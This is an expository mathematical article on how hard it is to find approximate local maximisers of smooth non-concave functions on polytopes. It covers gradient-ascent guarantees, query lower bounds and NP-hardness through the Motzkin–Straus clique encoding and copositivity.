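# The complexity of finding approximate local maximisers of smooth non-concave functions

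## What is an approximate local maximiser?

A local maximiser of a function is a point where the function's value is at least as large as at every nearby point. If the function is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upward, every local maximiser is also a global maximiser, and fast algorithms can find one. Many functions of practical interest, including the objectives used to train neural networks, are not concave. They can have many peaks, and finding the highest is generally infeasible, so the usual goal is a local maximiser instead. Because computers work to limited precision, the goal in practice is an approximate local maximiser, a point that comes close to being a local maximiser.

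How hard it is to find an approximate local maximiser depends on how the permitted error ε compares with the radius δ of the neighbourhood. When ε is at least of the order of δ², an algorithm that repeatedly steps uphill finds one quickly, however many variables there are. When ε is much smaller than δ², the task is NP-hard, even for quadratic functions on a cube. A fast algorithm for it would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

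### The definition

The function f takes a list x of d real numbers and returns one number. The allowed points x, called feasible points, form a polytope, which is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, written together as Ax ≤ b. A standard example is the box [0,1]^d, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The box has 2^d corners but can be described with only 2d inequalities. We write ‖x − y‖ for the ordinary straight-line distance between x and y.

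The function f is G-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ G‖x − y‖ for all feasible x and y. Its gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest increase. The function is L-smooth if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all feasible x and y. Roughly, G limits steepness and L limits curvature. For f(x) = x²/2 on the interval [0,1], the gradient is x, and both constants equal 1.

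A feasible point x is an exact local maximiser of f if there is some radius r > 0 such that no feasible point within distance r of x has a larger value of f. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) use the corresponding definition for minimisers in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic*. Much of the literature studies minimisation, which is equivalent to maximisation after replacing f by −f.

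The radius r in that definition can be as tiny as one likes and can differ from point to point. The approximate notion fixes it in advance:

A feasible point x is an (ε, δ)-local maximiser of f if f(y) ≤ f(x) + ε for every feasible y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ δ.

The notion, again for minimisation, comes from *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020). They call the word "local" "a bit of a misnomer", because for large δ the neighbourhood includes the whole feasible set. An (ε, δ)-local maximiser always exists, because a continuous function on a polytope has a highest point, which qualifies for every ε and δ. However, for arbitrary ε and δ, nobody knows a short certificate that would let a computer quickly confirm that a given point qualifies.

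Because δ is fixed, an exact local maximiser may not be an approximate one. For example, 0 is an exact local maximiser of f(x) = x⁴ − 0.001x² on [−1,1], because f(0) = 0 and f is negative at every other point within about 0.03 of 0. But f(0.1) = 0.00009, so 0 is not an approximate local maximiser when δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.00005.

### Value and distance

The parameter ε is a loss in the value of f, and δ is a distance between inputs. Neither measures how far x lies from a true local maximiser. For example, let f(x) = x/1000 on [0,1]. Its only exact local maximiser is 1, and 0 is the feasible point farthest from it. But a step of 0.1 from 0 gains only 0.0001, so 0 is a (0.0001, 0.1)-local maximiser. If instead f(x) = 1000x, the point 0.99 is within 0.01 of the true maximiser, but a step of 0.01 gains 10, so 0.99 is not an (ε, 0.01)-local maximiser for any ε < 10.

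In the steep case, a Lipschitz bound limits the loss in value, since a point within distance ρ of an exact local maximiser x* has value at least f(x*) − Gρ. In the flat case, no similar bound limits the distance to an exact local maximiser. Ahmadi and Hall (2026), in *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points*, make the same distinction for critical points, where the gradient vanishes. They call a point approximate if its gradient is small and near if it lies close to an exact critical point, and they treat the two as separate problems with separate proofs. For local optima, Ahmadi and Zhang prove that it is hard to find a point within a given distance of an exact local minimiser of a quadratic function, but that theorem by itself leaves open whether a point with small ε is easy to find.

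### Four scales of error

What makes δ² the natural yardstick for ε is Taylor's bound. If f is L-smooth, then for all feasible x and y

|f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(y − x)| ≤ L‖y − x‖²/2.

Within distance δ of x, the function differs from its linear approximation at x by at most Lδ²/2. To prove this for a point y in the polytope, we integrate the function's slope along the straight line from x to y, which stays inside the polytope. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most Lt‖y − x‖, so the derivative with respect to t differs from its value at x by at most Lt‖y − x‖². Integrating this bound over t from 0 to 1 gives L‖y − x‖²/2, which is at most Lδ²/2.

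Suppose now that x is a KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) point, meaning a feasible point from which no feasible direction improves f to first order. The linear approximation then gives no gain, so the true gain within distance δ is at most Lδ²/2, and x is an (Lδ²/2, δ)-local maximiser. The gradient at x is therefore enough to show that x is an (ε, δ)-local maximiser when ε ≥ Lδ²/2, but it may not be enough when ε is smaller. For example, x²/2 and −x²/2 on [−1,1] both have value 0 and gradient 0 at 0, but moving from 0 by δ increases the first by δ²/2 and decreases the second by δ²/2, because their curvatures have opposite signs.

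If ε ≥ Gδ, every feasible point is an approximate local maximiser, because a G-Lipschitz function cannot rise by more than Gδ within distance δ. The table gives the scales for L = 1, G = 1 and δ = 0.1. Its last column lists the solutions for f(x) = x²/2 on [0,1], whose true maximiser is 1.

| Scale | Range | Example | Solutions for x²/2 on [0,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | ε ≥ Gδ = 0.1 | ε = 0.1 | every point |
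| First-order | from Lδ²/2 = 0.005 up to 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | 0 to 0.05, and 0.99 to 1 |
| Second-order | ε well below 0.005 | ε = 0.0001 | 0.9999 to 1 |
| Global | δ at least the diameter, any ε | δ = 1, ε = 0.01 | 0.99 to 1 |

The point 0 counts as a solution in the first-order row, although it is the worst point in the interval. The slope there is zero, and curvature raises the function by only 0.005 over a distance of 0.1. An (ε, δ)-local maximiser at this scale can therefore be a poor solution. Reducing ε to 0.0001 rules out the point 0.

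In one variable, approximate local maximisers are easy to find because there are only two directions to try. With d variables, f may be flat to first order in every direction and curve upward only along a particular combination of coordinates. The second-order difficulty is finding such a combination among the directions that stay inside the polytope.

The global row describes a different problem. The box [0,1]^d has diameter √d, so when δ ≥ √d, an (ε, δ)-local maximiser is a point whose value is within ε of the global maximum. Daskalakis and colleagues show that finding one is hard even when ε is a constant, but the difficulty there is that peaks may be far away, and hardness at large δ does not by itself imply hardness at small δ.

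Comparing ε with Lδ², rather than with a fixed number, makes the scales independent of units. Multiplying f by 1,000 also multiplies ε, G and L by 1,000. Measuring x in millimetres instead of metres multiplies δ by 1,000 and divides L by a million, so Lδ² does not change. The two ends of the first-order scale meet at δ = 2G/L, and for larger δ there is no gap between the errors that the gradient can certify and the errors that every point satisfies.

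Papers divide the range of ε relative to δ in slightly different ways. Daskalakis and colleagues call δ < √(2ε/L), or equivalently ε > Lδ²/2, the local regime. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) finds the same scales in games. It calls ε = Ω(δ²), where ε/δ² stays above a positive constant as δ shrinks, the first-order stationary regime. The opposite is ε = o(δ²), where that ratio tends to zero. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos, 2026) sets its thresholds for ε at δ and δ² for functions with G = L = 1, and also explains these scales by the error of a Taylor expansion. Constants like the 2 in Lδ²/2 matter little in any of these papers. An error of ε = Lδ²/3, for example, is in a border zone, and Taylor's bound alone is not enough to locate exactly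 where hardness begins.

### Fast algorithms and hard problems

Calling a problem easy or hard requires a standard of speed. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of its input. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defends the custom of equating polynomial time with practical feasibility, but concedes that a program needing n^100 steps could never finish, even on an input of length 10. The custom holds up because exponentials soon grow much larger than polynomials such as n³. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30.

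The input to an optimisation problem has to include the function f. If f is quadratic, its coefficients are enough. For general functions, Daskalakis and colleagues give the algorithm a program that computes f and its gradient in polynomial time.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. The class NP contains those in which every yes answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. An example is deciding whether a social network with 1,000 members contains 20 people who all know one another. Given 20 names, a computer can quickly check all 190 pairs. Finding the names is harder, since there are more than 10^41 groups of 20 to consider. Whether every problem whose yes answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, that is, whether P = NP, is an open question. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP.

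The social network is a graph, which consists of vertices and edges, where each edge joins two vertices. Two vertices are adjacent if an edge joins them. A clique is a set of mutually adjacent vertices, and the clique number ω(G) of a graph G is the size of its largest clique. (G also denotes the Lipschitz constant, but the meaning will be clear from context.) Max Clique is the problem of computing ω(G). A stable set is a set of vertices no two of which are adjacent, and the Stable Set problem is to decide whether a graph has a stable set of a given size.

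Finding a largest clique and finding a largest stable set are equivalent problems. The complement of a graph has the same vertices and joins exactly the pairs that the original does not, so the cliques of one are the stable sets of the other. For example, the graph with vertices a, b, c and d and edges ab, ac, bc and cd has {a, b, c} as its largest clique and {a, d} as one of its largest stable sets. The complement has only the edges ad and bd, so {a, d} is one of its largest cliques.

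A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, which would mean P = NP. Max Clique and Stable Set are both NP-hard. Cai and colleagues rely on a 2006 theorem of David Zuckerman, which shows that for graphs with d vertices, it is NP-hard even to approximate the clique number ω(G) within a factor only slightly smaller than d.

To prove a problem NP-hard, researchers usually use a reduction, which efficiently translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one. For local maximisers, the reduction takes a graph and a number k and constructs, in polynomial time, a function f on a polytope. The approximate local maximisers of f lie in one region if the graph has a clique larger than k and in another if it has no clique of size k. One then runs a hypothetical fast algorithm for local maximisation on f and checks which region contains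 the point it returns. This procedure would approximate the clique number quickly, with an error far smaller than Zuckerman's theorem allows unless P = NP. Translating local maximisation into Max Clique instead would not be evidence that local maximisation is hard, because it would show only that it is no harder than Max Clique.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time on every input, but some methods may still do well on most of the functions people meet in practice.

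### Counting in 1/ε or in digits

A claim about speed must also specify whether running time is measured against 1/ε or against the number of decimal places in ε. For example, ε = 0.000001 has six decimal places, while 1/ε is a million. An algorithm that takes 1/ε steps is polynomial in 1/ε but exponential in the number of decimal places, because each further place multiplies its running time by ten. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly steps uphill, has a guarantee that is polynomial in 1/ε.

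Whether the problem is easy or hard can depend on the precision ε. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) studies the search for approximate KKT points on a polytope. If the precision is inverse-polynomial, meaning that 1/ε is at most a polynomial in the size of the rest of the input, gradient descent finds such a point in polynomial time, even with many variables. The paper's evidence of hardness applies only to inverse-exponential precision, where 1/ε can be exponentially large in that size. Daskalakis and colleagues write ε in unary, as a string whose length grows with 1/ε instead of with the number of digits, so that an algorithm polynomial in 1/ε counts as polynomial-time.

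Cai and colleagues prove that finding approximate local maximisers is hard even when ε and δ are both inverse-polynomial in the dimension d. The hardness therefore holds even for algorithms whose running time may grow polynomially in d, G, L, 1/ε and 1/δ together. A theorem that needed exponentially small errors would be weak evidence of difficulty, since few users need such precision.

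## When does following the gradient suffice?

For errors ε slightly above Lδ²/2, an algorithm that keeps stepping uphill always finds an (ε, δ)-local maximiser. The proof uses Taylor's bound twice, first to show that every step raises f by at least a fixed amount, and then to show that the point where the steps end is an (ε, δ)-local maximiser.

### The ascent step

Starting from a feasible point x, the algorithm replaces f by its linear approximation and looks for the best feasible point within distance δ. The gain that the linear approximation predicts is

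g(x) = max ∇f(x)·(y − x), over feasible y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ δ.

The value g(x) is never negative, because y = x is a candidate. The candidates form the intersection of a polytope and a ball, which is convex. Standard algorithms can maximise a linear function over such a set to any precision in polynomial time, even with many variables. If the computed value of g(x) is slightly too low, the final error grows by only the same amount.

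Let y* be the best point, and fix a number s between 0 and 1 (s may equal 1). There are two cases.

If g(x) > sLδ², the algorithm moves a fraction s of the way from x to y*. The new point lies on a line segment between two feasible points, so it is feasible. The linear approximation rises by s·g(x), which is more than s²Lδ². The move has length at most sδ, so by Taylor's bound the approximation error is at most s²Lδ²/2. Therefore f rises by more than s²Lδ²/2.

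The algorithm stops if g(x) ≤ sLδ². Then, for any feasible y within distance δ of x, the linear approximation to f at x increases by at most sLδ² from x to y, and its error at y is at most Lδ²/2. So f(y) ≤ f(x) + (s + 1/2)Lδ², and x is an (ε, δ)-local maximiser with ε = (s + 1/2)Lδ².

Let B be the largest value of f minus its smallest. The steps together cannot raise f by more than B, so the algorithm takes fewer than 2B/(s²Lδ²) steps. With B = L = s = 1 and δ = 0.1, it takes fewer than 200 steps, and the error is ε = 0.015.

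Lowering s brings ε closer to Lδ²/2 but sharply increases the bound on the number of steps. In the same example, s = 0.1 gives ε = 0.006 with up to 20,000 steps, and s = 0.01 gives ε = 0.0051 with up to two million. No positive s gives ε = 0.005. If an error ε above 3Lδ²/2 is acceptable, the algorithm can be run with s = 1 and a larger radius r, chosen so that 3Lr²/2 = ε. Any solution for radius r is also a solution for δ, and the algorithm takes at most 3B/ε steps. Since B is at most G times the diameter of the polytope, this bound is polynomial in the dimension, G and 1/ε.

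The algorithm can do much better on a particular function than in the worst case. Take f(u, v) = uv on the square [0,1]², for which B = L = 1, and again let s = 1 and δ = 0.1. At the starting point (0.5, 0.2) the gradient is (0.2, 0.5) and g is about 0.054, above the threshold of 0.01. The first step moves to about (0.54, 0.29) and raises f from 0.10 to 0.157. After ten steps the algorithm reaches the global maximiser (1, 1), but if it starts at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero, it never moves.

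### Projected gradient ascent and KKT points

Projected gradient ascent is more common in practice. It moves from x to x⁺, the feasible point closest to x + ∇f(x)/L. When x + ∇f(x)/L is feasible, this is ordinary gradient ascent. When the ball limits the ascent step, y* is also a projection, the feasible point closest to x + λ∇f(x), with λ chosen so that y* is exactly δ from x.

A similar argument covers projected gradient ascent. Let r be the length of the step from x to x⁺. Because x⁺ is the closest feasible point to x + ∇f(x)/L, the angle at x⁺ between that target and any other feasible point is at least 90 degrees. Taking x as the other point gives ∇f(x)·(x⁺ − x) ≥ Lr², so by Taylor's bound the step raises f by at least Lr²/2. Taking any feasible point y instead gives ∇f(x)·(y − x⁺) ≤ Lr‖y − x⁺‖. The gradient changes by at most Lr between x and x⁺, so the linear gain available within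 distance δ of x⁺ is at most 2Lrδ. If r ≤ sδ/2, that gain is at most sLδ², and x⁺ is an (ε, δ)-local maximiser with the same ε as before. Every longer step raises f by more than s²Lδ²/8, so the method takes at most about 8B/(s²Lδ²) steps. This is four times the earlier bound, or about 800 steps in the example. Daskalakis and colleagues treat the tractability of this regime as folklore, and state a bound of order BL/ε queries for the minimisation version.

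Both methods stop moving exactly at KKT points, where g(x) = 0 and x⁺ = x. The length of the gradient is the wrong test on a polytope, because there may be no feasible point where it is small. For example, f(x) = x has gradient 1 everywhere on [0,1], including at its maximum. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a point with a small gradient exists is NP-hard, even on [0,1]^d and with a constant tolerance. A KKT point always exists, because every global maximiser is one.

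If δ is at least the diameter D of the polytope, the ball contains every feasible point and the ascent step becomes a step of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm (1956), which maximises the linear approximation over the whole feasible set and moves part of the way towards the maximiser. *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023) credits the first convergence proof for smooth non-concave functions to Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*. He showed that the linear gain over the whole set, known as the Frank–Wolfe gap, falls at a rate of 1/√t after t steps. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) gives an explicit bound on the gap of √(2hLD²/(t + 1)) once t is large enough, where h is the maximum value of the function minus its value at the starting point.

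Setting this equal to sLδ² gives about (D/δ)² times as many steps as the local rule. On a box with 100 variables and δ = 0.1, the factor is 10,000. Each step takes very little computation, however, because the linear approximation on a box is highest at a corner, which we can find from the signs of the gradient's entries.

### Minima that pass the test

The guarantee is weak, since even a global minimum can satisfy it. For f(x) = Lx²/2 on [−1,1], the global minimum 0 is an (Lδ²/2, δ)-local maximiser. An algorithm that starts there stops at once, with a value L/2 below the maximum. For L‖x‖²/2 on [−1,1]^d, the shortfall grows to Ld/2.

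Choosing a smaller δ does not help, because the permitted error shrinks in the same proportion as the gain from a move of length δ. The point 0 passes at every radius, and nearby points also pass when s is positive. The linear gain at a point x close to 0 is L|x|δ, so the algorithm stops immediately if it starts where |x| ≤ sδ. With s = 1 and δ = 0.1, these points make up a tenth of the interval. From any other start, the algorithm climbs to an endpoint or very close to one. It never returns a point worse than its start, but this is the only guarantee on the final value.

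No method that uses only the value and gradient at 0 can fix this, because −Lx²/2 has the same value and gradient there and is maximised at 0. Evaluating the gradient at a second point, just to the right of 0, would distinguish the two functions, since it is negative for −Lx²/2 and positive for the other. In many variables it is much less clear where to put the second point.

The gradient proves much more at a point where every feasible move loses value to first order. At the corner (1, 1) of the square, f(u, v) = uv has gradient (1, 1), and every feasible move reduces u, v or both. For short moves, the first-order loss outweighs any gain from curvature, so the gradient alone shows that the corner is an exact local maximiser. Difficulties arise only in directions where f is flat, or nearly flat, to first order.

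### How many gradient evaluations does it take?

The step counts above are upper bounds, and a better algorithm might need fewer steps. To rule this out, researchers count queries, which are points at which the algorithm obtains the value of f and some of its derivatives. They do not count computation between queries. Lower bounds on the number of queries do not depend on P ≠ NP.

Most of these results concern unconstrained problems, where f is defined on the whole space and the task is to find a point where its gradient has length at most τ. Gradient ascent with steps of ∇f(x)/L does this in at most 2LB/τ² steps, where B now only needs to bound how far f can rise above its starting value. Setting τ = sLδ gives the same bound as before, 2B/(s²Lδ²).

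Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, prove that gradient ascent is optimal here up to a constant factor. Every algorithm needs at least a constant times LB/τ² queries on some L-smooth function. This holds even if the algorithm makes random choices, and even if each query returns all the derivatives of f.

The proof uses a function whose coordinates form a chain. At a point where only the first few coordinates are nonzero, the derivatives reveal at most one further coordinate. So an algorithm that moves only along coordinates it has already discovered gets at most one new coordinate per query, and the gradient's norm stays above τ until the algorithm has discovered nearly the whole chain. The proof handles deterministic algorithms that guess ahead by choosing the directions of the axes in response to their queries, so that every guess misses.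 For randomised algorithms, it rotates the axes at random. The chain has to be long, so a lower bound of T queries uses functions of 2T + 1 variables for deterministic algorithms and on the order of T² log T variables for randomised ones.

The bound also applies to finding approximate local maximisers. Suppose that x is an (ε, δ)-local maximiser of an unconstrained function, with ε = (s + 1/2)Lδ². A step of length δ along the gradient raises f by at least δ‖∇f(x)‖ − Lδ²/2, and this cannot exceed ε, so ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ (1 + s)Lδ. Finding x is therefore at least as hard as finding a point with a gradient that short, which takes at least a constant times B/(Lδ²) queries in high dimension. For s = 1, the ascent algorithm uses a number of queries within a constant factor of this lower bound. For small s, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of order 1/s².

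Faster algorithms exist for functions that satisfy stronger conditions. The table gives the number of queries in terms of τ alone, for algorithms that use only function values and gradients, with no limit on the dimension.

| What changes at a bounded rate | Queries that suffice | Lower bound, 2017 | Lower bound, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient | τ^(−2) | τ^(−2) | unchanged |
| The gradient and second derivatives | τ^(−7/4) | τ^(−12/7) | τ^(−7/4) |
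| The gradient, second and third derivatives | τ^(−5/3), times a logarithm | τ^(−8/5) | τ^(−5/3) |

At τ = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the three rates in the second column are 100 million, 10 million and about 4.6 million (before the logarithmic factor). The 2017 lower bounds in the last two rows come from a companion paper, *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II*, and apply to deterministic algorithms. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Dongruo Zhou, 2026) closed the small gap they left, using a construction that replaces each link of the chain with a block of coordinates. Zhou found the construction with the help of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

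*Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that randomised algorithms do no better in the second row. An automated system powered by GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the research for the paper. Algorithms that evaluate second derivatives directly can reach τ^(−3/2). But all these rates are for finding a point where the gradient is short, and the minimum of Lx²/2 is such a point.

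*Sharp worst-case evaluation complexity bounds for arbitrary-order nonconvex optimization with inexpensive constraints* (Cartis, Gould and Toint, 2018) shows that first-order methods still achieve the τ^(−2) rate under constraints that take little computation to enforce. It also gives an example that proves this bound is sharp for a wide class of constrained problems.

With few variables, however, both constraints and function values can make a large difference. *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness* (Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) collects the known results. In one variable, a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of τ^(−2) queries if it uses only gradients, but only about log(1/τ) if it also uses function values. In two variables, using function values alone, the optimal rate is τ^(−1) on the whole plane and τ^(−1/2) on the square, where a solution may also lie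 on the boundary. On the box [0,1]^d, the corresponding algorithms need about τ^(−(d−1)/2) queries, so from five variables onwards their dependence on τ is no better than that of projected gradient ascent.

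## How does a quadratic function encode the largest clique in a graph?

When a quadratic function of many variables has zero gradient at a point, finding a feasible direction in which it curves upward from there can amount to finding a large clique in a graph. The connection comes from a theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus published in 1965.

### The Motzkin–Straus theorem

The adjacency matrix A of a graph with d vertices is the d × d matrix with Aᵢⱼ = 1 if vertices i and j are adjacent and Aᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise, so its diagonal entries are 0. The expression xᵀAx is the sum of Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j, which equals twice the sum of xᵢxⱼ over the edges because each edge appears in both orders.

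The theorem concerns the simplex, the set of points whose coordinates are never negative and add up to 1. A point x of the simplex divides one unit of weight among the vertices. If we draw two vertices independently, using these weights as probabilities, then xᵀAx is the probability that they are adjacent. Drawing the same vertex twice does not count, since a vertex is not adjacent to itself.

Motzkin and Straus proved that the largest value of xᵀAx on the simplex is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the clique number.

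Dividing the weight equally among the vertices of a largest clique reaches this value. If each vertex of a clique with m vertices has weight 1/m, two draws are adjacent unless they coincide, which happens with probability 1/m. So xᵀAx = 1 − 1/m, which is 1 − 1/ω for a largest clique. In the graph with edges ab, ac, bc and cd, dividing the weight equally among a, b and c gives 2/3, while dividing it equally among all four vertices gives only 1/2.

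To show that no point does better, Liberti (2019) shifts weight between non-adjacent vertices. Among the points that maximise xᵀAx, choose one with as few positive coordinates as possible, and suppose that two of these coordinates belong to non-adjacent vertices i and j. Move an amount t of weight from i to j, where a negative t moves weight the other way. Since Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢᵢ and Aⱼⱼ are all 0, xᵀAx changes linearly with t. It has a maximum at t = 0, which lies in the interior of the interval of allowed values, so it is constant on that interval. We can therefore move all the weight from i to j and still have a maximiser, but one with fewer positive coordinates, which contradicts our choice.

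The vertices with positive weight therefore form a clique of some size m. Two draws are then adjacent unless they are the same vertex, so xᵀAx = 1 − Σxᵢ². The m positive weights add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/m by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Hence xᵀAx is at most 1 − 1/m, which is at most 1 − 1/ω.

Finding the global maximum of a quadratic function on the simplex is therefore at least as hard as computing ω, which is NP-hard. A rough estimate of the maximum is much easier to get. De Klerk's *The complexity of optimizing over a simplex, hypercube or sphere* describes a method that evaluates the function at every point of the simplex whose coordinates are multiples of 1/m and keeps the largest value. The error is at most 1/m of the function's range, and for fixed m the number of points is polynomial in d. But clique numbers of 10 and 11 correspond to maxima of 0.9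 and about 0.909. To guarantee telling them apart, m must be about 100, and for a graph with 100 vertices the grid then has more than 10^58 points.

### Why local maximisation stays easy on the simplex

The theorem does not by itself show that local maximisers are hard to find. A clique is maximal if no other vertex is adjacent to all its members. A maximal clique can be much smaller than the largest clique, and finding one is easy. But some maximal cliques do not correspond to local maximisers of xᵀAx on the simplex, and some local maximisers do not correspond to maximal cliques.

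Some local maximisers do not come from a clique. On the path with edges ab and bc, the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 give xᵀAx = 1/2, the global maximum, although a and c are not adjacent. Conversely, some maximal cliques do not give local maximisers. *A General Regularized Continuous Formulation for the Maximum Clique Problem* (Hungerford and Rinaldi, 2017) uses a graph with an edge {1, 2} and a triangle {3, 4, 5}, where each vertex of the triangle is adjacent to exactly one end of the edge. The edge is a maximal clique, and dividing the weight equally between its ends gives 1/2. Moving a fraction t of the weight, taken equally from both ends and spread evenly over the triangle, raises the value to 1/2 + t²/6. This example corrected an error in the literature that Liberti's survey repeats.

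Immanuel Bomze repaired the correspondence by adding half the sum of squares, which gives the function xᵀAx + ½Σxᵢ². Shifting weight t between two non-adjacent vertices now adds a t² term, so the function is strictly convex along that line and cannot have a local maximum in its interior. Every local maximiser therefore puts all its weight on a clique. On a clique of m vertices, the function equals 1 − ½Σxᵢ², which is largest when all m vertices have equal weight.

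When the weight is divided equally over a clique of m vertices, the partial derivative is 2 − 1/m for each vertex in the clique and 2n/m for an outside vertex adjacent to n of its members. If n = m, the outside vertex has the larger derivative, 2, so moving weight to it increases the function. If n < m, its derivative is at most 2 − 2/m, so moving weight to it decreases the function to first order. The local maximisers are therefore exactly the equal divisions of weight over maximal cliques, and the function's value at each is 1 − 1/(2m).

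A greedy search finds a maximal clique. It starts with any vertex, goes through the others once, and adds each vertex that is adjacent to everything chosen so far. Each rejected vertex is non-adjacent to at least one chosen vertex, so the final clique is maximal. With d vertices, this takes fewer than d²/2 adjacency checks.

A local search may find a clique much smaller than the largest one. If the graph consists of a clique of 50 vertices and a separate edge, a search that starts at one end of the edge stops with a clique of size 2 and a function value of 0.75, while the global maximum is 0.99. The function can also have many local maximisers. If 30 vertices are split into ten groups of three, with an edge between every two vertices from different groups, each choice of one vertex per group is a maximal clique and gives a local maximiser, for a total of 3^10 = 59,049.

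In *Standard Quadratic Formulations of Many NP Problems*, Miri, Emami and Wang (2026) use this kind of function to encode all 21 problems on Karp's list of NP-complete problems. One of these problems is deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula. A global optimum answers this question, but a local optimum may correspond to an assignment that satisfies only some of the clauses. In all these encodings, the height of the highest peak contains the information about ω, and an algorithm that stops at whichever peak it reaches first can miss it.

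### From a global question to a local one

To make a local problem hard, we need a function whose behaviour near one known point depends on ω. The functions that Cai and colleagues use have this property. For a number k ≥ 1, define on the box [0,1]^d

f_k(x) = xᵀAx − (1 − 1/k)(Σxᵢ)².

The origin is a corner of the box, and both f_k and its gradient are zero there. For any other x in the box, let s = Σxᵢ, which is positive. Then x/s lies on the simplex, and the Motzkin–Straus theorem gives

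f_k(x) = s²[(x/s)ᵀA(x/s) − (1 − 1/k)] ≤ s²(1/k − 1/ω),

with equality when x/s maximises xᵀAx on the simplex.

Multiplying x by t multiplies every product xᵢxⱼ by t², so f_k(tx) = t²f_k(x). The sign of f_k is therefore constant along each ray from the origin. If f_k is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, and since f_k(0) = 0, the origin is not a local maximiser. Otherwise f_k is never positive, and the origin is a global maximiser.

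If ω > k, set the coordinates of a largest clique to t and the rest to 0. Then f_k equals t²ω(ω − k)/k, which is positive for every t > 0, so the origin is not a local maximiser. If ω ≤ k, then f_k is at most 0 on the whole box, so the origin is a global maximiser.

For k = r − ½, a graph has a clique of r vertices exactly when the origin is not a local maximiser of f_k. Subtracting ½ avoids the case k = ω, in which f_k is zero along a whole ray and the origin is only one of many global maximisers. A polynomial-time algorithm for testing whether a given point is a local maximiser of a quadratic function on a box would therefore solve the clique problem in polynomial time, so the test is NP-hard.

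The function f_k is quite ordinary, and Cai and colleagues show that it is L-smooth with L = 2d. The difficulty comes from the number of coordinates that have to change together. In f_k, the product xᵢxⱼ has coefficient 1/k for each adjacent pair, counted in both orders, and −(1 − 1/k) for all other pairs, including i = j. If we leave the origin by changing fewer than k coordinates, the corresponding vertices cannot contain a clique of size k or more, so the theorem applied to those vertices shows that f_k decreases. To increase f_k, we have to change more than k coordinates, and their vertices have to contain a clique of size greater than k.

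If the origin is not a local maximiser, a clique of r vertices is a short proof of that. If it is, nobody knows of a short proof that works for every graph. Liberti therefore classifies the problem of confirming a local optimum as co-NP-hard, where co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. A fast test would settle both answers, so it would still imply P = NP.

### Three vertices with k = 2.5

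With three vertices a, b and c, and k = 2.5, the function is f(x) = xᵀAx − 0.6(a + b + c)², where a, b and c also stand for the coordinates of x. The table compares the triangle, which has all three edges, with the path, which has only ab and bc.

| Point (a, b, c) | Triangle | Path |
|---|---|---|
| (t, 0, 0) | −0.6t² | −0.6t² |
| (t, t, 0) | −0.4t² | −0.4t² |
| (t, 0, t) | −0.4t² | −2.4t² |
| (t, t, t) | 0.6t² | −1.4t² |
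| (t, 2t, t) | 0.4t² | −1.6t² |

For the triangle, ω = 3 is greater than k. At (t, t, t) the edges contribute 6t² and the penalty is 0.6 × 9t² = 5.4t², so f = 0.6t² and the origin is not a local maximiser. But f falls if we increase any one coordinate or any two together, so an algorithm that tried only such moves would wrongly report the origin as a local maximiser.

For the path, ω = 2 is less than k. The edges contribute 2b(a + c), which is at most 0.5(a + b + c)² because the product of two numbers is at most a quarter of the square of their sum. Therefore f ≤ −0.1(a + b + c)², and the origin is the only global maximiser. The bound is exact when b = a + c, as in the last row of the table.

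### Copositive matrices

Testing whether the origin is a local maximiser is equivalent to a standard matrix problem, testing copositivity. A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every x with no negative entries. Multiplying x by t > 0 multiplies xᵀQx by t², so it is enough to check small x, and the small x with no negative entries are exactly the points of the box near the origin. The origin is therefore a local maximiser of −xᵀQx on the box if and only if Q is copositive. For f_k, the matrix is Q = (1 − 1/k)J − A, where J is the matrix of all ones, and it is copositive exactly when ω ≤ k. Applying this criterion to the complement of the graph shows that kA + kI − J, where I is the identity matrix, is copositive exactly when the largest stable set has at most k vertices, which is the form Ahmadi and Zhang use.

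Copositivity resembles positive semidefiniteness, which requires xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every x, including those with negative entries. Positive semidefiniteness is easy to test, since at most d steps of Gaussian elimination are enough, with total work of order d³ (Murty and Kabadi, 1987, *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*).

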